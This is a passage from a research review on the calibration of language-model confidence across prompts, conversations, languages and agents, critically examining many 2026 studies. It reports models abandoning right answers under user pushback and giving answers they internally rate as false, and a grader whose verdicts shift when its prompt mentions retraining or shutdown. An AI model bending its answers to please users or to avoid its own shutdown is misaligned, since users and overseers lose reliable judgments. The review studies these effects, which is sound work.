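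The wording mattered even more for Gemma, which hardly abstained with the original instruction until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their results therefore describe models and prompts for which abstention works, so they conflict less than they first appear to with the penalty experiments, where models almost never abstained.

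The study doesn't establish whether a stated threshold changes the underlying confidence. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't, because confidence from the first phase still predicted abstention in the fourth. But if the instruction had halved every confidence, the original values would have predicted abstention just as well. Measuring confidence again under the instruction doesn't solve the problem, because any probability given to the abstention option reduces the probability left for the answers. An ECE computed from those probabilities could make the model look underconfident when it had only become more likely to abstain.

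### Training with penalties

Penalties have a much larger effect when they are part of training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small Qwen models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong one. The models trained with L = 10 and L = 0 behaved very differently on competition mathematics.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
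| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The model trained with a 10-point penalty for errors (L = 10) gave up about three right answers for each mistake it avoided, which raises the score when the penalty is ten points but lowers it when the penalty is one. On logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per question when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points. The model trained with L = 20 was too cautious and abstained on every question.

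Each of these models has learned one threshold, but an assistant's users face very different stakes. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that read the penalty from the prompt. It abstained only slightly more at higher penalties and didn't match the models trained for one penalty each. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that failed in a similar way. Its developers blamed the noise from sampling targets across the full range during training, while another group argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk.

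In theory one model should be enough, because the same probability can be compared with any threshold. The difficulty is getting that probability right. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately.

### A sentence about consequences

Ordinary users write that the answer is for a patient, or that they could lose their job, rather than stating a penalty of 3 points. Such a sentence doesn't specify L, and it may suggest that not answering would also do harm. The correct threshold for answering is therefore unclear, but confidence should still change only as much as accuracy does.

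Adding such sentences became popular in 2023 with EmotionPrompt, a technique that appended lines such as "This is very important to my career" to try to improve answers. That work and the more recent study of emotional additions described earlier were both about performance, not calibration.

*Context Over Content* (2026) tests the effect of a single sentence in a different task, where one model grades text. The researchers kept the text and the grading instructions the same and added one sentence to the grader's system prompt. One version said that low scores would lead to retraining, another that they would lead to permanent shutdown, and a third that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The deployment version made the grader more lenient, although the researchers had expected it to make the grader stricter because it promised a reward for high scores instead of threatening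 a penalty for low ones.

A consequence can therefore shift a judgment in an unexpected direction even though it has no bearing on the quality of the text. But the experiment measured changes in verdicts, not confidence, and the consequences depended on the grader's score. A grader might soften its verdict to avoid causing a shutdown, whereas a model whose prompt mentions a patient has no similar reason to favour one answer over another.

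### Gain and loss wording in high-stakes advice

FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark from October 2026, contains only high-stakes decisions and varies the wording of the odds, not the stakes. Its 240 scenarios, described in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), cover health, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each describes an action with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, in a gain version and a loss version. The gain version might mention an "80% chance of success" and the loss version a "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

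The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o mini raised that average with a rate of 63.3%, while the other six models ranged from 21.6% to 33.4%. Of the changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain", and the rest were between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to advising against the action in the loss version, followed by yes to "uncertain". Together these two made up 92% of the changes, so when the loss wording changed the advice, it nearly always made it more cautious.

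Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeating the same version changed the recommendation 7.1% of the time, while switching versions changed it 34.3% of the time. Since both versions gave the same probability, the wording must have changed how the models weighed the outcomes or how readily they committed to a recommendation.

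The models also rated their confidence in each recommendation from 1 to 5. The loss wording raised these ratings by 0.35 points on average, which fits the move from "uncertain" to "no", but human readers saw no significant difference in how certain the replies sounded. Most of the scenarios have no agreed right answer, so there is no way to tell whether the higher ratings were better or worse calibrated. Stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced the changes in recommendation to 6.7%, about the level of random variation, and cut the average difference in self-rated confidence from 0.48 to 0.15.

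## How different confidence signals move as a conversation continues

The experiments described so far measure confidence in several ways. Verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and activation probes should at least move in the same direction after the same message if they all measure the same quantity. Tran tested this in *Not One Belief* by measuring all four in the same conversations.

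In these conversations, a model answered a factual question and the user then sent a follow-up. Tran wrote the follow-ups to separate what the user does (asks again, agrees or objects) from any answer the user supplies. For each question, every follow-up continued from the same first answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 trivia questions. Its first answer was right on 119 of them.

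| User's message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Agrees | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| Objects, names no answer | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |

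Nearly all the corrections came from messages that contained the right answer, and adding an objection made little difference. Tran concludes that the supplied answer moves the model and the user's stance does not. That is true of corrections but not of damage, because an objection with no answer in it cost the model 60% of its right answers. (Most of the 15 right answers apparently lost when the user supplied the right one are grading errors, by Tran's own check.)

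### Four signals on the same answers

The next table shows how accuracy and each signal's average changed from the first answer to the second. The probe is a classifier that Tran trained on the first answers and then left unchanged.

| User's message | Accuracy | Verbalized confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
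| Agrees | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

For a confidence signal to stay calibrated, its average has to change by as much as accuracy does, and none of the four signals did this across all the messages. Verbalized confidence came closest when the user pressed a wrong answer, falling by 0.17 while accuracy fell by 0.15. But it also fell by 0.15 when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose by 0.25, so the extra turn probably caused both drops. Sequence likelihood rose even when the user only asked again, which didn't make the answers more accurate.

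P(True) barely moved except when the user pressed a wrong answer. On the questions where Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so it averaged at most about 0.15 afterwards. This means Qwen was giving the user's answer while rating it as probably false.

Tran also computed ECE and AUROC for the message that objects and states a wrong answer, using the 195 questions with a readable stated confidence at both turns.

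| Signal | ECE before / after | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.497 / 0.375 | 0.56 / 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.230 / 0.411 | 0.85 / 0.63 |
| Probe, on questions it wasn't trained on | 0.118 / 0.260 | 0.85 / 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.220 / 0.203 | 0.85 / 0.86 |

Pushback improved the calibration of verbalized confidence, seriously damaged that of sequence likelihood, and had almost no effect on that of P(True). Researchers who each measured only one of these signals would therefore reach different conclusions about how pushback affects calibration.

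The lower ECE for verbalized confidence after the objection is not real progress, because the model had come close to reporting no confidence in any answer. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 while accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, so the signed gap widened from −0.31 to −0.34. ECE still fell because some of the first answers had been overconfident. Underconfidence contributed 0.40 to ECE before the objection and 0.36 after it, while overconfidence contributed 0.09 before and 0.02 after.

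### Which results held on other models

The effect of supplied answers is the best-supported result. In every full-size combination of model and question set that Tran kept, an objection that supplied the right answer corrected at least four times as many wrong answers as asking again or agreeing did. The effect also held across 27 rewordings of the messages.

The signals behave less consistently across models. In Qwen2.5-7B, verbalized confidence fell after all four kinds of message on all six question sets. No other model with usable readings showed this pattern, and in Phi-4 verbalized confidence rose after all four kinds. In a later check of four more models, sequence likelihood rose after a repeated question in three of them, and P(True) stayed within 0.03 of its starting value. The probe's average fell in three of the four, whereas it had risen in Qwen2.5-7B.

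Tran claims that the probe's score follows the answer a model keeps, whether or not that answer is true. On unseen questions, when an answer stayed wrong after the user asked again, the score rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama 3 8B, but the rise didn't hold up for the other four models. On the questions used to train the probe, the score rose in all 24 combinations of model and question set. However, the probe had fitted those questions almost perfectly, so it scored wrong answers near 0, and almost any change at the next turn would have raised the score.

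The ECE comparison comes from one model, one question set and one kind of message. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that ECE rose for nearly every signal they tried. Their figures for the same model's sequence likelihood on trivia questions resemble Tran's, so the two sets of results differ mainly on the other signals. One message can evidently raise one signal's ECE and lower another's, but nobody knows how often this happens.

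The comparison of signals was also exploratory. Tran had preregistered a prediction that verbalized confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. A second preregistered prediction was that the probe would predict correctness after persuasion better than verbalized confidence would, but its advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero.

Tran then examined errors that remained after one repetition of the question. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 such errors. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, starting a fresh chat corrected none, and supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. Two preregistered replications, covering four models in total, gave broadly similar results. Repetition therefore does not justify higher confidence in an answer, although sequence likelihood usually rises.

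Offering the option to abstain helped more than you would expect from the number of corrected answers. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and on 62% of the answers that had stayed right, so it withheld about 71 right answers. If the right answers it still gave did not change, about 43 of the 48 answers it gave were correct, compared with 114 of 195 before.

### Why the signals come apart

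Sequence likelihood depends on the text before the answer, and each turn of a conversation adds to that text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the effect outside conversations, using five open models and four question sets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt in front of it. The average likelihood was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by likelihood also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. When a question is repeated in a conversation, the model's first answer is already in the text and easy to copy, which would explain why the likelihood of the second answer goes up.

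Stated confidence seems to depend partly on something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and response scale, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. For token probabilities, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

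Some of that difference is expected. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict abstention very well even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This supports Kumaran's view that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer, provided that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. That assumption is doubtful for reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

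Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, probed the internal activity of small open models. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it would state. Both probes worked in Qwen2.5-7B, but they relied on nearly perpendicular directions in that activity. This suggests the model has information about its own accuracy that isn't reflected in its stated confidence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because perpendicular probes can still give correlated predictions when the activity is correlated along their two directions.

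Even when models state their confidence directly, different ways of asking for it give answers that agree weakly at best. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and for a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points. The rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When the models gave a number of 90 or more, they still passed 26.8% of the time, although under that penalty any confidence above 67% justifies answering.

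Confidence signals can respond to different messages and disagree about the same conversation, yet still estimate a single underlying confidence, if each has its own bias. For example, copying could easily bias sequence likelihood upwards without changing what the model "believes". Tran therefore goes a little too far in arguing that such signals cannot all estimate the same confidence. Either way, the results show that the signals aren't interchangeable, so a correction fitted to one may be useless or harmful for another.

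### When the user adds information

It is hard to test whether confidence responds to evidence by using pushback, because an objection may not contain any evidence. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues used conversations in which the evidence only grows. Besides the city-guessing game described earlier, they used a version of Twenty Questions and two sets of quiz questions whose clues get easier. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

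They also proposed a new signal, P(Sufficient). The researcher shows the model its answer, asks whether the clues so far are enough to establish that exactly this answer is correct, and records the probability the model gives to "yes". For P(True), the researcher asks only whether the answer is true.

Kendall's τ measures whether confidence rises over a conversation. Across all pairs of turns, it is the share in which confidence rose minus the share in which it fell, so 1 means a rise at every turn and 0 means no trend. For the larger model of each family, the table gives the calibration error by stage of the conversation (InfoECE), followed by τ.

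| Signal | City, Llama 70B | City, Qwen 72B | Twenty Questions, Llama 70B | Twenty Questions, Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.46 / 0.29 |
| P(True) | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.69 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 / 0.82 | 0.28 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.67 |

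Most of the signals were far too high throughout. Averaged over all turns, these models named the right city only 16–19% of the time, while their verbalized confidence was typically above 0.7. P(Sufficient) did much better for Llama and in the city game, but for Qwen in Twenty Questions it was no better calibrated than the others. On the quiz questions, where only one answer fits the clues, agreement among samples often did as well as P(Sufficient) or better.

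The success of P(Sufficient) is a little surprising, because it isn't designed to equal the chance of being right. If four cities fit the clues equally well, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a calibrated confidence is 0.25. But the clues are not sufficient to identify the city, so P(Sufficient) should be 0. The two numbers converge only as the clues single out one answer. P(Sufficient) may have looked well calibrated partly because accuracy was low and it was the only signal that was also low.

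A high τ is also an imperfect measure of good behaviour, because more information should raise a calibrated model's average confidence but can lower its confidence in a particular conversation. If a model gives one city a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the next clue is four times as likely for the second city, the two become equally probable and the model's confidence should fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

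The placebo clues described earlier also included statements true of every city, such as that it has shops or markets. In the city game, they raised P(True) by about 6 points on average, and by 15 for Qwen 72B. In Twenty Questions, P(True) fell by about 4 points. Tran found that P(True) barely moved when the user just asked again, so it evidently doesn't always respond the same way to turns that add no information.

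Zhang and colleagues consider P(Sufficient) the most robust signal because it often fell after a placebo. For Llama 70B in the city game, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03, compared with 0.28 after a real clue. But a placebo adds no information and doesn't make the earlier clues less informative, so confidence should have stayed at 0.14. Qwen 72B's P(Sufficient) fell almost equally after a placebo (from 0.65 to 0.53) and a real clue (to 0.52), so it does not appear to track evidence.

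The format of the clues also affected confidence. When the researchers condensed a conversation into a short summary, accuracy changed by less than one point on average, but Qwen 7B's P(Sufficient) in Twenty Questions dropped from 0.63 to 0.13. The paper's appendix reports that summaries improved the calibration of P(Sufficient) for the larger Llama and worsened it for the smaller one, but it seems to have the two models swapped. The error it gives for the larger model's P(True) in the city game, 0.661, nearly equals the smaller model's average P(True) (0.807) minus its accuracy (0.145). If the models are swapped, summaries improved the calibration of P(Sufficient) for the smaller Llama and worsened it for the larger one.

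### Drift without pressure or new information

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* tests whether confidence drifts when the user neither objects nor adds information. It is one of the few studies of calibration across turns to use leading commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). After the model first answered a question, the user sent four follow-up requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" As a control, the model answered the same question five times in separate chats. The table gives the published ECEs.

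| Model and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Gemini, one conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| GPT-5.2, one conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| Claude, fresh chats | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini, fresh chats | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
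| GPT-5.2, fresh chats | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

A fresh chat contains nothing from the chats before it, so each repetition is the same experiment and the results should differ only by chance. The fall in error from 0.327 to 0.005 across fresh chats must therefore come from the way the study measured calibration. The paper instead interprets it as a natural improvement with repetition, which it says a continuous conversation prevents.

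The grading probably explains the fall in Gemini's ECE. Gemini's stated confidence changed by only 0.002 between the first and last chats, so its ECE can have fallen only if the recorded accuracy rose by about a third. The study planned 150 questions but used 15 per model, and five of those 15, also a third, were open-ended questions with no single right answer. If Gemini was almost certain of everything and those five answers were marked wrong, ECE would be about 0.33. If they were marked right in the later chats, or left out, ECE would be close to 0.

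The pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even at the error rate that makes it most likely, the probability of getting each of five questions wrong the first time and right the next four times is about four in a million. All three models also show a steep fall between the first chat and the second.

In the continuous conversations, ECE follows a similarly odd pattern for all three models, high at turns 1, 3 and 5 and low at turns 2 and 4. The models come from different companies, so the pattern probably comes from the procedure they shared. GPT-5.2's jump to 0.629 looks like another grading effect, since its stated confidence rose by only 0.007. Perhaps a reply to "Is there anything important you would add?" doesn't restate the answer and was marked wrong for that reason.

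There may have been even fewer than 15 usable questions. The paper reports 56 error degrees of freedom for its tests of whether ECE varies by turn, which fits 15 questions, but by the usual formula its reported effect sizes imply 24 for all three models, which fits seven. The source of the confidence figures is also unclear. According to the paper, the models gave them in reply to "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", which the user asked once per conversation, at a random turn. One reply per conversation can't provide confidence figures for both the first and fifth turns, and the question doesn't call for a number.

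The only statistically significant change in confidence was a fall of 0.032 for Claude. It came almost entirely from the five open-ended questions, where confidence fell by 0.094, while confidence on factual questions didn't change. Claude may well have become more hesitant about matters of opinion, but the open-ended questions have no right answers, so we can't tell whether its calibration improved or worsened.

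### What a sound test would need

It is still plausible that a model's own earlier answers affect its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the answer, and significantly worse calibrated, when it appeared as their own. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that showing a model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer. Both experiments concern a single step, so neither shows that the effect grows over a conversation.

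A repeat of the self-anchoring study could borrow from these designs. It should use questions with one checkable answer, and at every turn the researchers should ask the model to restate its answer and give its confidence as a number. They can make these requests in a copy of the conversation that they then discard, so the requests don't affect later turns. The graders should see only the restated answers, without knowing which turn they came from.

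The fresh chats should stay as a check on the procedure. If ECE varies across them by more than sampling noise, the other results can't be interpreted. One added condition should present the model's first answer as the user's, and another should replace the elaborations with irrelevant text of the same length. Without these conditions, drift caused by having more text in the conversation could be mistaken for an effect of the model's own answers.

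Such a study also needs far more questions because small samples inflate ECE. If a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong during a conversation, about 300 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy. If confidence stayed steady, they would give the same chance of detecting a 5-point change in the signed gap. Researchers should measure at least two signals in the same conversations, such as verbalized confidence and agreement among sampled answers.

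## Audits that look for miscalibrated regions in existing data

In the experiments on pushback, suggestions and stakes, researchers chose the contexts in advance. An auditor instead starts with answers whose confidence and correctness have been recorded, and searches them for groups in which confidence does not match accuracy.

Miscalibrated groups can exist even when overall calibration is perfect. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns some patients a 0.6 risk of cancer. Of these patients, 60% do have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one half of them and 20% in the other. The score of 0.6 would then be correct on average, but too low for every patient in the first half and too high for every patient in the second.

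Grouping loss measures this kind of error. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence, and it is one of three parts of the score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the average squared difference between each confidence level and the share of positive outcomes at that level. Irreducible loss is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew every true probability. In the cancer example, the three parts are 0, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to a Brier score of 0.24.

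Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers can only estimate a minimum for the grouping loss. They divide answers with the same confidence into groups and calculate how much accuracy varies between the groups. This gives a minimum because it misses any variation within a group. For the earlier model that reports 0.80 with or without an objection, the grouping loss is at least 0.0048, which is also how much its Brier score improved when each context got its own confidence. The square root is 0.07, so accuracy typically differs from the reported confidence by 7 points.

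The estimate can also be too high, because small groups differ by luck and because a wide confidence bin mixes answers whose exact confidences already reflected their different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues corrected for both problems and still found grouping loss in existing image and text classifiers, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

A large grouping loss can come from miscalibration that varies by context or from poor discrimination. A model that reports 0.70 for every question, easy or hard, has a large grouping loss even if its calibration is the same in every conversation. An auditor who finds miscalibrated groups therefore still has to work out which of the two they reflect.

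### Groups of questions

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, were the first to study grouping loss in models that generate text. They asked Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people, and measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. Across all answers, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was worse for obscure people than for famous ones, and it varied even more by nationality, from satisfactory for Americans and French people to very poor for Indian and Chinese people. Nationality may not be the cause, because the Indian and Chinese people in the data may also have been more obscure.

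Chen and colleagues also used a decision tree to find groups automatically. The tree sorted questions by the model's internal representation of them, and the researchers measured the groups on questions they hadn't used to build the tree. Their Brier scores count "right" and "wrong" as separate outcomes, which doubles every figure. Halving the published grouping losses and taking the square root gives a typical difference in accuracy of only about 3 points for Mistral's answers about birth dates and about 15 points for LLaMA 7B's answers about who composed a piece of music.

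Grouping loss weights each group by its size, so a typical difference of three points is consistent with stark differences between nationalities. If a nationality made up 1% of the questions and its accuracy was 30 points below the reported confidence, it would add only 0.0009 to the grouping loss, equivalent to a typical difference of 3 points over all questions.

Ordinary recalibration, which adjusts all answers with the same confidence in the same way, did not fix this problem. On the composer questions, it reduced LLaMA's typical calibration error from 36 points to 3 (by the same conversion), but the estimated grouping loss rose from the equivalent of 15 points to 21. This may be because the method often maps several confidence levels to one, which discards distinctions between answers.

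### The miscalibration field

A decision tree puts each question in one group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead estimate an error for every question. They call this the miscalibration field:

δ(x) = P(correct | question x) − confidence in the answer to x

A negative value means overconfidence, so the sign is the reverse of the signed calibration gap.

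A single right or wrong answer reveals little about δ, so the method averages over similar questions. Deciding which questions count as similar is the hard part, because two questions on one subject can have errors in opposite directions. The method learns a suitable measure of similarity without any labelled groups:

1. Record the model's internal state when it has read the question, which is a long list of numbers.
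2. Use a small neural network to convert that list into a position in a new space.
3. For each question, average the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence over the training questions, with more weight on those nearby.
4. Train the network to make the squares of these averages as large as possible.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in a local average, so the training moves overconfident answers closer together and does the same for underconfident ones. A penalty for having too few neighbours stops it from isolating every question, which would make each average reflect only whether one answer happened to be right. In artificial data with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, the estimated field correlated at 0.95 with the true one, although the pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect.

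Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain exam questions on many subjects, and MedMCQA contains medical exam questions. In HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They used new questions to measure calibration error in the regions where the estimated field was above 0.05 or below −0.05. The table shows how much the error in the worse region exceeded the pooled error, using a smoothed version of ECE.

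| Benchmark | Models with an excess of 0.06 or more | Models with an excess below 0.02 | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.132 (Qwen3 8B) |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0.124 (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.110 (Gemma 3 1B) |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0.084 (Llama 3.2 1B) |

Hidden miscalibration is therefore common but not universal. In 17 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, this method found almost no miscalibration hidden by the pooled score. In the 18 combinations with an excess of at least 0.06, the worse region held 41% of the test questions on average, so most of these regions are not small. Gemma's worse region on MMLU-Pro, however, held only 0.7% of roughly 1,200 test questions, or about eight, and a perfectly calibrated model could easily show an error of 0.1 on eight answers by luck.

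To check how much the search would find in meaningless data, the researchers shuffled the training labels and repeated the procedure 20 times for each of six combinations. Excess error ranged from 0.049 to 0.135 with the real labels, while the averages with shuffled labels ranged from 0 to 0.063, and the real figure was clearly higher in every combination. The highest shuffled average, for Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, is unlikely to be due to luck because the results varied little between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.007). Shuffling leaves the confidences unchanged, so the outcome minus the confidence is still lower where confidence is high, and the search may have just separated high-confidence predictions from low-confidence ones.

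The HH-RLHF results also need a different reading from the others, because the confidence there is always the probability that the first reply is preferred, even when the model rates the second higher. If the model gives the first reply 0.2 and the true figure is 0.4, the method labels it underconfident, although it is overconfident in its own choice, the second reply, which it gives 0.8 when the true figure is 0.6. The search network may also have learned to predict human preferences better than the model does. Its "regions" would then be the pairs of replies where its predictions differ from the model's, and these pairs need not share a topic or situation.

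Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't claim to explain why a region is miscalibrated. For Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro, the regions contained questions from a mix of subjects, so subject alone didn't explain the miscalibration. In several model families, the calibration field varied more in larger models, which is some reason to doubt that scale alone will solve the problem. But the study used base models and single questions, so it doesn't show how much a commercial assistant's calibration varies within real conversations.

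### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026), the context is the identity of an AI agent. Running a coding agent is expensive, so a developer might want to stop a run as soon as its outcome is clear. Cao audited a separate program that reads the first steps of an agent's run, predicts success or failure, and stops the run once the program's own confidence reaches 0.95.

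The data were 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. For each agent, Cao trained the program on the other nine. The table gives signed gaps (mean confidence minus accuracy) before and after a correction for each agent's success rate. A developer couldn't apply this correction to a new agent, because it requires knowing how often the agent succeeds.

| | Predictions of success | Predictions of failure |
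|---|---|---|
| All agents, uncorrected | 0.019 | 0.106 |
| All agents, corrected | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Agents above 0.10 after correction | GPT-5 mini: 0.142 | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.111; Claude Opus 4.6: 0.105 |

The pooled gap for predictions of success is low mostly because it averages GPT-5 mini's large gap with the other nine agents' predictions. GPT-5 mini accounts for 235 of these 2,465 predictions. The program's confidence in those 235 averaged 0.97, but only 78% were right. They contribute 0.018 of the uncorrected pooled gap of 0.019, so the errors for the other nine agents nearly cancel or are close to zero.

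A single agent also accounts for most of the improvement in the predictions of failure. Every recorded run by Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, but the program predicted failure for 25 of them. Those 25 predictions contribute 0.067 of the uncorrected pooled gap of 0.106. The correction sets their probability of failure to zero, which alone would reduce the gap to about 0.04.

Cao tested whether calibration varied broadly between agents by leaving out two agents at a time and scoring both with one program. Across the 45 pairs, the median difference between the two agents' corrected gaps was 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure, both below the 0.05 criterion Cao had set in advance. But a median can easily miss one badly calibrated agent, because each agent appears in only 9 of the pairs.

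GPT-5 mini's error on success (a median of 0.138) and Claude Opus 4.6's error on failure (a median of 0.111) persisted whichever other agent Cao left out. Each repetition used the same runs by these two agents, so the results show that the errors don't depend on the training data, but not that new runs would have the same errors.

The pattern didn't replicate on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The program made no confident predictions of success for GPT-5 mini there, so that error couldn't be tested. It made 45 predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6, with a gap of 0.062 and an interval from −0.11 to 0.26, which is compatible with no error or with one larger than the original.

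### The same questions in different languages

When an auditor compares agents or nationalities, the tasks or questions may differ too. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, avoided this by using benchmarks with the same questions in 29 and 42 languages. They tested three small open models before and after instruction tuning, which trained the models on examples of instructions and good replies in widely used languages.

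The table shows results for four languages from the larger collection, Global MMLU, before and after tuning on the OpenHermes dataset. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right.

| Language | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B | ECE, Gemma 2 2B | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1% / 52.9% | 0.032 / 0.311 | 0.020 / 0.074 |
| Arabic | 32.9% / 37.6% | 0.055 / 0.354 | 0.025 / 0.084 |
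| Bengali | 30.1% / 33.2% | 0.069 / 0.373 | 0.027 / 0.086 |
| Amharic | 26.8% / 28.1% | 0.071 / 0.187 | 0.055 / 0.064 |

Gemma's calibration became much worse in all four languages because its confidence rose far more than its accuracy. But the language with the least training data didn't have the largest error. Although Gemma barely beat guessing in Amharic, it was also less confident there. Its mean confidence was at most 0.47 in Amharic, since mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and probably close to 0.84 in English. Low accuracy in a context is therefore a poor guide to calibration.

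Huang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning worsens calibration in every language, but their tables include exceptions. Tuning Llama on a different dataset, Tulu 3, reduced its ECE in Amharic from 0.055 to 0.047. On the 29-language benchmark, Mistral 7B's overall ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning on OpenHermes.

They also tried label smoothing, which makes the training targets slightly less certain by spreading a tenth of the probability evenly over all the options. With it, Gemma's ECE was 0.045 in English, 0.047 in Arabic, 0.046 in Bengali and 0.083 in Amharic. Label smoothing improved calibration in all four languages, even without training examples in the rarer ones, but Amharic went from the best calibrated of the four to the worst.

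### From a region to a cause

Because the questions are the same in every language, the differences between languages must come from the language version, including the quality of the translation. Most audits can't support such a conclusion. For example, a chatbot may look overconfident in its logs after users object only because of which answers they chose to dispute.

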